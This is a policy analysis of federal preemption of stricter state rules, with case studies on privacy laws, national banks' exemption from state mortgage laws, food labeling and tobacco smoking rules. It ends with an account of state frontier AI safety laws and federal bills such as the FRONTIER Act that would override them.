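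Connecticut offers more direct evidence. Its senate majority leader proposed a privacy bill with a right to sue in 2020 and a revised version in 2021. Both failed after heavy lobbying. The law that passed in 2022 had no right to sue, and its sponsor acknowledged working out the final language with a lobbyist for an industry coalition. Consumer Reports supported it, but only to prevent a weaker law.

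The industry asked for different privacy laws in different states. In *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), a report from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, a Montana senator describes finding lobbyists pushing Utah's weaker model in his state while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. Companies that mainly wanted uniformity should have backed the same model in both states. They may have been asking for what they thought each legislature would pass, but even then they were willing to give up some uniformity for a milder law.

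By June 2026, supporters of the SECURE Data Act counted 22 states with privacy laws, though some of those laws may not have taken effect yet. At least 19 were in force from January 1, 2026, when the laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect. Counting Florida's law, which applies mainly to very large companies, makes 20. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is strict enough to ban the sale of sensitive data outright.

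EPIC warned in 2025 that the industry would use weak state laws as the basis for a weak federal one. The Republican bill of 2026 partly bears this out. Its sponsors can describe it as the consensus of the states, and a bill that Amazon drafted did much to shape that consensus.

### Why demand was not enough

Congress easily overrode California's spam law in 2003 but could not agree to override its privacy law in 2022. By then Californians had been using their privacy rights for more than two years, and in 2020 they had voted to strengthen those rights and create an agency to enforce them. The spam law had never taken effect, so few people stood to lose anything they already had. California also had more power in the House in 2022, because the Speaker was a Californian who could keep a bill off the floor. Industry demand for a national law is not enough when a state with a strong law of its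 own can block the bill.

California's resistance explains less of the failure in 2024. The Speaker was then from Louisiana, and the bill still failed, mostly because of disagreement over the right to sue. Much of the industry wanted preemption without that right, which no bipartisan bill offered.

The industry's success in the states may also have made it less willing to compromise. In the earlier worked example, a firm that saw an even chance of a costly new state law would accept any federal ceiling that cost it less than $35 million a year. If the spread of milder laws cut that chance to one in ten, the firm would accept only a ceiling that cost less than $15 million a year. Reformers in Congress would then have to settle for a weaker national law or go without one.

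## Bank lending, food labels and smoking: what followed when stricter rules were overridden

It is usually hard to measure what people lose when a federal rule displaces a stricter state one, as it was with California's spam law. Mortgage lending offers much better evidence, because in 2004 a federal regulator exempted some lenders from state laws while their competitors still had to obey them.

### National banks escape state lending laws

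An American bank can choose between a state charter and a national one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. Their fees fund it, so it has a reason to keep the national charter attractive.

A 1994 federal law against abusive mortgages covered only loans with extremely high rates or fees, about 1% of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. These laws typically limited penalties for early repayment, restricted loans that ended in one large "balloon" payment, and required lenders to check that borrowers could afford to repay.

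Lenders argued that such laws would cut off credit, and some evidence supported them. A comparison of counties on either side of state borders found fewer subprime applications and fewer loans where the law was stricter. Some people who went without a loan may have been better off, but others presumably lost a chance to buy a home or refinance.

In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or to its subprime subsidiary, First Franklin. A general rule followed in February 2004. According to a bulletin the OCC (2004) sent to bank executives, it exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their federal powers. The OCC (2004) also announced two standards of its own, one against lending on the value of the collateral without regard to whether the borrower could repay, and one against unfair and deceptive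 practices. These general principles replaced specific state limits on what a loan could contain. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved to national charters in 2004.

### Riskier mortgage terms

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used the rule to study how lenders respond when a restriction disappears. They examined about 7 million mortgages from 2002 to 2005 that lenders had bundled and sold to investors, about half of them in states with predatory lending laws.

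Comparing national banks before and after the rule would prove little, because lending standards were falling everywhere. The researchers therefore subtracted the change among other lenders in the same states:

effect = (national banks after − national banks before) − (other lenders after − other lenders before)

This comparison could still mislead if something else affected national banks and other lenders differently in 2004. In a second test, the researchers made the same calculation for states without predatory lending laws, where the OCC's rule changed little, and subtracted the result. They also compared loans within the same county and month, so that a local housing boom could not account for the result.

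They concentrated on prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and so make it expensive to refinance a bad one. All the state laws restricted these penalties. In the first comparison, the rule made a national bank's loan about 15 percentage points more likely to carry one, compared with an average of about 32% across loans. The penalties also lasted four months longer, compared with an average of eight months. Loans that let borrowers put off repaying the principal became about 4 points more common. Interest-only loans, which the state laws did not prohibit, became slightly less common at national banks than at their competitors, which suggests the banks were responding to the exemption rather than just taking more risk of every kind.

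National banks also began lending to weaker borrowers. Their borrowers' average credit score fell by 41 points relative to that of other lenders' borrowers in the first comparison, but by only about 10 in the second. The effect on prepayment penalties also shrank but remained substantial. The direction of the results is therefore more certain than their size. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), the final version published four years later, again found a significant increase in prepayment penalties, this time compared with national banks in states without the laws.

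A prepayment penalty can benefit borrowers by letting lenders accept people they would otherwise refuse. Without one, borrowers whose credit improves will refinance elsewhere and leave the lender with the riskiest borrowers. Whether borrowers gained or lost depends partly on how many later defaulted.

The exemption also affected lenders that did not receive it. In counties where national banks already had a large share of the market, their competitors responded by making more adjustable-rate, interest-only and postponed-repayment loans, each up by 5 or 6 points in the 2015 draft. They didn't add prepayment penalties, because state law still limited those. In counties with few national banks, competitors hardly changed their lending. The riskier loans that competitors made in counties with a large national-bank share were also about 5 points more likely to default. State laws still applied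 to these lenders but protected their customers less than before, because the lenders could compete on terms the laws did not restrict.

### More defaults in part of the market

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) measured defaults among about 1.1 million subprime and similar mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. Almost a quarter of the loans defaulted, meaning the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. The study compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, and adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other differences.

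Its main result concerns fixed-rate refinancing loans. The odds of default are the chance that a loan defaults divided by the chance that it does not. Before the exemption, the odds for a national bank's loan in a state with a strong law were 0.653 times those in a state without one. For loans made in 2004 after the exemption, the figure was 0.864, an increase of 32%. Measured against the same baseline, the odds for independent companies in the states with strong laws rose by 10%. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so the national banks' odds rose 20% more than the change in the market would explain. If about 12% of these loans would have defaulted anyway, which is the average for this type, that increase raises the share to about 14%.

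The same calculation produces very different figures for other loans. A figure above 1 means national banks' loans got worse relative to independent companies' loans.

| Type of loan | Share of the sample | Loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinancing, fixed rate | 17% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Refinancing, adjustable rate | 31% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Home purchase, fixed rate | 13% | 1.02 | 0.90 |
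| Home purchase, adjustable rate | 38% | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Ding and colleagues point out that state laws mostly restricted refinancing, so the exemption should have mattered less for home purchases. North Carolina's law did not cover purchases at all. That would explain a figure near 1, but 0.69 would mean that national banks' loans improved a great deal compared with everyone else's. More likely, independent companies' purchase loans deteriorated for other reasons during the boom. If so, those companies are an imperfect guide to what would have happened to national banks without the exemption, which weakens the refinancing result too.

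The published version of the study, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), again found that default risk increased more among exempt lenders. But it reported the strongest evidence for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report had found almost nothing. Both versions point to refinancing, which state laws covered most fully, but no single estimate from either deserves much confidence.

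The comparison could also understate the harm from the exemption. If independent companies took more risks because national banks had become more aggressive, as Di Maggio and colleagues found, then some of that harm appears in the comparison group and is subtracted from the estimate. This may explain part of the odd result for home purchases.

### How far the exemption explains the financial crisis

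John Dugan, who headed the OCC from 2005 to 2010, told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that preemption had not caused the crisis. According to *Statement of John C. Dugan* (Dugan, 2010), national banks and their subsidiaries made only 10% of subprime mortgages from 2005 to 2007, while lenders subject to state law made 72% of all non-prime loans. (Medill (2010), a student news service, reported his figure for national banks' subprime share as 12% to 14%.) The national banks' non-prime loans also had a somewhat lower delinquency rate, at 22% compared with 25% for nonbank lenders.

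This is a strong argument against blaming the crisis on the OCC but a weaker defense of the exemption, which could have made the crisis worse without causing it. The lenders counted as "subject to state law" also included those in states without strong laws. Ding and colleagues report that in states with predatory lending laws, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. Those figures include federally chartered savings institutions, which another regulator had exempted in 1996, and some of the growth came from the collapse of independent lenders after 2006.

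Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that the direct effect on national banks can explain about 10% of the increase in prepayment penalties and similar features. Competitors' responses would add to that. The exemption was therefore probably a minor cause of the crisis. Lax lending was widespread well beyond the exempt banks, and falling house prices turned it into mass default. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) uses the same exemption to study how extra credit can drive a local boom in house prices and jobs, and then a slump.

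Dugan instead concluded from the same facts that the federal government should set minimum standards for every mortgage lender, covering proof of income, down payments and low introductory rates. He thought the crisis would have been much less severe if such rules had existed ten years earlier. His argument has some force because a bank that refuses to make bad loans can lose business to a lender that makes them. But the federal government can set minimum standards for every lender without banning stricter state rules.

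Congress adopted much of this approach in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act required all mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, sharply restricted prepayment penalties, and ended the exemption for national banks' subsidiaries. It also ruled out field preemption for the national banks themselves. The main federal banking statute now overrides a state consumer finance law "only if" the law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). It no longer overrides a state law merely because that law "conditions" what a national bank does.

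The new test has not ended the argument. *Cantero* concerned a New York law that makes banks pay interest on money they hold for borrowers' taxes and insurance. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not applied the test properly, and did not decide whether the law survived. The federal appeals courts for New England and New York have since disagreed about such laws, and the OCC has taken up the question in its own rulemaking, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Irreconcilable Differences*.

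### A demanding food label

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 shows that industry pressure for preemption can produce a strict national rule. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labeling bills. Food manufacturers, who by then sold most of their products nationally, lobbied Congress to override state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that the first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, while state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The administration accepted preemption after legislators wrote tough requirements and let the states enforce but not change them.

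The law required nearly all packaged foods to carry a standard panel listing calories, fat, sodium and other contents, and it made the FDA define claims such as "low fat". States could not require a nutrition label that differed from the federal one. But a state could sue in federal court over a misleading label after giving the FDA notice, so enforcement did not depend only on the agency having time to act. Congress also let states require warnings about the safety of a food.

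The economist Alan Mathios measured one effect of the federal law in a study of salad dressing sales at New York supermarkets, published in 2000. Before the law, makers of low-fat dressings generally listed the fat content voluntarily, and most makers of fattier ones did not. Once the law made every brand disclose its fat content, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so many shoppers had evidently not guessed that a missing label meant more fat. The study shows that the federal rule gave shoppers information that companies had been withholding. It does not show that people became healthier, and salad dressing is a small part of anyone's diet.

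### A weak one

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified (GM) food, starting on July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. The food industry therefore had reason to fear both Vermont's law and the spread of similar laws to other states.

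Vermont has about 0.2% of the US population, so national companies could have afforded to stop selling there. Instead, several, including General Mills and Mars, announced that they would label genetically modified products nationwide. Printing one more line on every package is cheaper than keeping a separate stock of packages for Vermont, so the California effect evidently does not always require a large state.

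The industry first sought preemption without a mandatory label. A bill that would have barred state GM labels and left disclosure voluntary passed the House in July 2015, by 275 votes to 150, but could not get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The industry then accepted mandatory federal disclosure, which President Obama signed into law on July 29, 2016, four weeks after Vermont's labeling law took effect. The food companies behaved much like the firm in the earlier worked example, which offered a real federal rule only when it could not get a cheaper alternative through Congress.

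They gave up little in this concession. Under the federal law, a company can disclose GM ingredients with words, a symbol, or a code that shoppers have to scan with a phone. The Agriculture Department's rules exempted products in which no modified genetic material could be detected, such as many refined sugars and oils. The department cannot fine a company that breaks the rules or order a recall. The ban on state labels applied immediately, but the federal requirement did not become compulsory until January 2022. For more than five years, no law in the country required a GM label.

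There was a good argument for overriding Vermont's labeling law. Scientists broadly agreed that GM foods were no riskier than others, and in May 2016 the National Academies of Sciences reported that it found no substantiated evidence of greater danger to health. Many people also thought a prominent label would wrongly suggest to shoppers that the food was dangerous. If a label gives no useful safety information, requiring food companies across the country to print it is wasteful, and Vermont should not be able to impose that cost on everyone else.

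Vermont's supporters could answer that the label was not a warning. People may want to know how their food was made for religious, environmental or other reasons, much as some want to know whether eggs came from caged hens. Later evidence also favored them over critics who feared the label would confuse people. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared, and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. Perhaps people trust a product more when its maker is open about it. The finding is tentative because the labels were in force only briefly. It weakens the claim that the labels would frighten people, but supporters still lacked evidence that GM food is dangerous.

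Congress probably did very little harm to consumers' health when it replaced Vermont's label with a weaker one, but consumers lost some information that many of them wanted.

### The tobacco industry takes smoking rules away from towns

States can override local rules much as Congress can override state ones, and the tobacco industry relied on this for decades. In the 1970s, towns and counties began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces. The companies had money and well-connected lobbyists in state capitals, but they could not fight restrictions in hundreds of city councils at once.

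Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995 that he could not compete with local health campaigners because they were the neighbors and friends of the officials who voted. He said the campaigners could not compete with him in the capital, and that the industry's "first priority has always been to preempt the field", federally if possible and otherwise through the states. Crawford was dying of throat cancer and had turned against his old employers, but company documents released through lawsuits in the 1990s support his account. In a 1994 presentation, Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, said statewide laws would move the fight from communities to legislatures, where the company was stronger.

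The companies seldom made this argument themselves in public. Dearlove, Bialous and Glantz (2002) used internal documents to show that the industry, led by Philip Morris, paid restaurant and hotel associations to oppose smoking bans and created new associations where it could not find a willing one. These groups promoted "accommodation", meaning separate areas for smokers and nonsmokers. Restaurant owners did have reason to worry that if only their town banned smoking, smokers could drive to a restaurant in the next town. A statewide rule, strict or lax, would remove that problem.

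Events in California in 1994 help distinguish the restaurants' motive from the tobacco companies'. The state's restaurant association supported a bill to ban smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, which would put every restaurant under the same rule. The bill passed. Philip Morris spent millions of dollars, most of the campaign's funding, on Proposition 188, a ballot measure that would have replaced both the new state law and local ordinances with weaker statewide restrictions. Supporters presented the measure as a way to get tough, uniform rules, but about 70% of voters rejected it. The restaurants accepted a strict rule as long as it was uniform, while Philip Morris tried to weaken a rule that was already uniform.

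The industry did better in North Carolina, a major tobacco-growing state. A 1993 law required state-controlled buildings to set aside at least a fifth of their space for smokers where practical. It also barred local governments from adopting stricter rules after three months, and local officials hurried to pass dozens of rules before the deadline. The state did not ban smoking in restaurants and bars until 2010.

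Paul Mowery and colleagues (2012) estimated the effect of such laws across the country. States that barred local smoking rules had fewer local restrictions, as one would expect. A smaller proportion of their indoor workers also had a smoke-free workplace, and their smokers were less likely to support smoking restrictions. The last result suggests that local debate can change people's minds, and that a ban on local rules prevents that debate. These states also differed from others in ways that could have produced the same pattern, such as how much tobacco they grew. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but adjustment can't rule them all out.

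States can reverse laws that bar local smoking rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 states with such laws for at least some workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 at the end of 2009. Illinois let its towns regulate smoking again in 2005. Many of them banned smoking in public places, and a statewide ban took effect in January 2008.

### Why the results differed

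The industries' motives do not explain why some of these laws worked better than others. Food manufacturers wanted to block state labeling rules in both 1990 and 2016, yet the 1990 law still gave shoppers something valuable.

The strictness of the replacement explains much more. The nutrition law and California's workplace smoking ban each replaced many local rules with a demanding one, while the OCC replaced specific limits on loans with general principles. North Carolina's law guaranteed space for smokers and blocked the local rules that would have protected everyone else. The weak replacement for GM food did less damage because the rule it displaced had little to do with safety.

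How strict the federal rules were depended in turn on who could refuse the industry what it wanted. In 1990 food companies needed votes from legislators who insisted on tough labels. The OCC could grant banks their exemption without a vote in Congress, so reformers had no chance to demand stricter federal lending standards in exchange.

Enforcement also mattered. The nutrition law let state officials help enforce the federal rule. The OCC, by contrast, claimed that only it could enforce even the state laws that still applied to national banks. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that states could sue the banks to enforce those laws, but the worst of the loans had already gone bad by then.

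## State AI laws and the federal attempts to override them

California nearly enacted a much stricter frontier AI law than any state has now. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down.

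Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, missing small models used dangerously while burdening large ones used harmlessly. Partly because of that dispute, the next round of state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found when it compared proposals in California, New York and Michigan.

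### The three state frontier laws

Newsom signed one of those bills, SB 53, a year after the veto. It applies most heavily to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

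Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that all frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents.

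Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
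| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training costs | Frontier developers with revenue over $500m | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | Up to $3m for repeat violations |

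The fines show how far the states retreated from SB 1047. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million under SB 1047, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

### Colorado's broader law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, regardless of how much computing power they needed. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

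Colorado legislators postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them, explain unfavorable results and offer a human review. The original act, often cited as the leading example of a burdensome state AI law, never took effect.

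### How far the laws conflict

The three frontier laws barely conflict. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on March 1, New York and Illinois require a report by March 4 and California by March 16, so the developer can meet every deadline by finishing its report in three days. One published framework can also serve all three states with minor changes, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no rule elsewhere. Similarly, email marketers before 2003 could satisfy nearly all state spam laws with one set of practices.

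Some compliance costs do add up across states. New York and Illinois each require large developers to keep information about their ownership and business on file with the state, and officials in three states may read similar definitions differently. But these costs are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California can also let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

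Supporters of a national rule have a better argument about what states might do next. A developer can switch off a chatbot feature in one state, but it cannot easily train a separate model for that state, so one state's strict rule on training would affect the whole country. Two states could also impose requirements that no single model could meet. For example, one might require developers to correct a model's racial bias while another forbade them to adjust its answers by race. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) argues that experience with earlier digital technologies has already shown that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

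This argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which deal with what AI systems decide, than for the frontier laws, which so far mostly require developers to publish and report information. It also concerns conflicts that states could create, and Congress has to judge how likely those conflicts are.

### Two attempts to override the states without a replacement

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium broadly covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, but exempted laws that helped AI spread. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to keep it within the rules for budget bills, which need only a simple majority.

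Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium could override her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. Even so, its supporters did not have the votes to keep it.

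Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but he conceded defeat in early December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames both failures on the lack of a meaningful federal standard. That omission had united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else, against preemption. Transformer predicted that the industry would have to concede far more on its next attempt.

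### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. He directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether their existing powers could displace state rules, and he asked his advisers to draft legislation.

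The order has not stopped state laws on frontier AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following summer. By November 2026, New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The federal effort has come closest to success in Colorado. The order had criticized the state's AI Act by name, on the theory that a ban on discriminatory results might force a model to give false answers. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case. Legislators replaced the act in May. But they had been trying to rewrite it since 2024, and much of the pressure came from businesses and the governor, so the lawsuit probably sped up a change already under way.

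The order also led to a proposal to Congress, a legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. It called for overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would let states keep their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. States would also keep control of zoning for AI infrastructure and of their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

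Blackburn released her own draft that month. She said it answered the president's call for a single national rulebook and would protect children and creators instead of giving AI companies an "amnesty", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Less than a year earlier, she had led the move to strike the moratorium. She evidently objected to overriding the states with nothing in return, and other senators who voted with her may have felt the same way.

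### The June draft: federal duties and three years of preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Much of its 269 pages dealt with jobs, research and cybersecurity. The part on frontier developers would make most of the state requirements federal, including published frameworks, reports on new models and whistleblower protections. It adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents instead of the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

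The draft also went beyond the state laws. Every six months, large developers would have to bring in an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to inspect their work. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but under the draft the verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The federal government could fine developers up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could also go to court.

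In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the displaced laws to include the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Laws on the use of AI and lawsuits under common law would survive.

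The Future of Privacy Forum points out that development and use are hard to separate. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public. But if its law forced a developer to retrain a chatbot before release, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control over AI but said it did too little to justify overriding the states. LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

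The three-year limit partly answers Buzbee's objection that nobody can correct a ceiling set at the wrong level. If the federal program failed, states could regulate again after three years without waiting for Congress. But AI can change a lot in that time, and Congress could extend the limit before it ran out.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the sections on jobs and research, and it sorts developers into three tiers.

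Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years is a large frontier developer. It must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit. Developers in the highest tier, which begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must have a licensed verifier assess them at least every six months.

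Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the bill, argues that the tiers keep the burden on a handful of companies and spare startups. The tiers would also place stricter requirements on some developers than state law does. A company that had earned $200 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53, because its revenue would be below the state law's threshold.

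The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in other ways. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require injury or property loss. The Act would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if no harm followed. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so a developer could no longer comply with a framework that required very little.

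The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A model expected to produce $100 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, would pass because the expected damage is $50 billion. Many people would not consider that acceptable, especially if the people at risk were not the ones who benefited. The old chemicals law also made regulators weigh risk against economic value, and the estimates would be far less certain for AI than they were for asbestos.

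The verifiers' power is also unclear. They could recommend changes, and the developer would have to respond within 14 days, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, though regulations might add one. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, which could attract good firms to a risky business but would also give verifiers less reason to be careful. The main safeguard is that the government must generally revoke the license of a verifier that approves unsafe models.

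### The power to stop a model

The biggest addition to the June draft lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and generally lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as mainly about visibility, but with a "big stick attached".

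Developers would get some protection in exchange. They could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which would have to expedite the case, but a provisional order would be almost immune from review. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent improvised or politically motivated bans but leave the government without a backup if the procedure proved too slow.

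### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. It bars state requirements on what developers disclose, who audits them, and what incidents they report to governments, where those requirements concern catastrophic risk or safety incidents. States could still pass laws on privacy, consumer protection, child safety and their own purchases of AI. California's law on training data would probably survive, since it was not written to deal with catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, much as the nutrition labeling law let states enforce a standard they could not change.

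According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the earlier preemption. ARI was less satisfied, and titled its 2026 paper *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Several parts of the clause could be disputed in court. It applies to state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, says it would override new state laws. If "new" means laws passed after the federal one, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 might all survive. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and the sponsors say they want a uniform national standard. A court could well read "new" to mean any duty that the federal act does not impose.

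The wording may also protect more state power than the sponsors intended. Read literally, the clause would let states pass a law like SB 1047, because a duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing dangerous models are not rules about disclosure, audits or incident reports. To challenge such a law, a developer would have to argue that it conflicted with the purposes of the federal act, as the carmaker successfully did in *Geier*. Negligence lawsuits would probably survive too, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, although it lacks the June draft's explicit protection for common-law claims.

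In another respect, the clause is too broad. It would bar states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving AI models of any size, but the federal reporting requirement covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The under secretary could raise the federal threshold but not lower it. Unless Congress changed the law, a growing number of models could fall outside the federal reporting rules, and states could not require incident reports for them.

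The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Its sponsors dropped the three-year limit when they narrowed the preemption. States would lose fewer powers than under the June draft, but the loss would last until Congress voted to restore them.

### The Senate draft, and plans that would keep stronger state laws

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were writing a bill that would put more responsibility on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays the report, describes a duty of care for developers of the most capable models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

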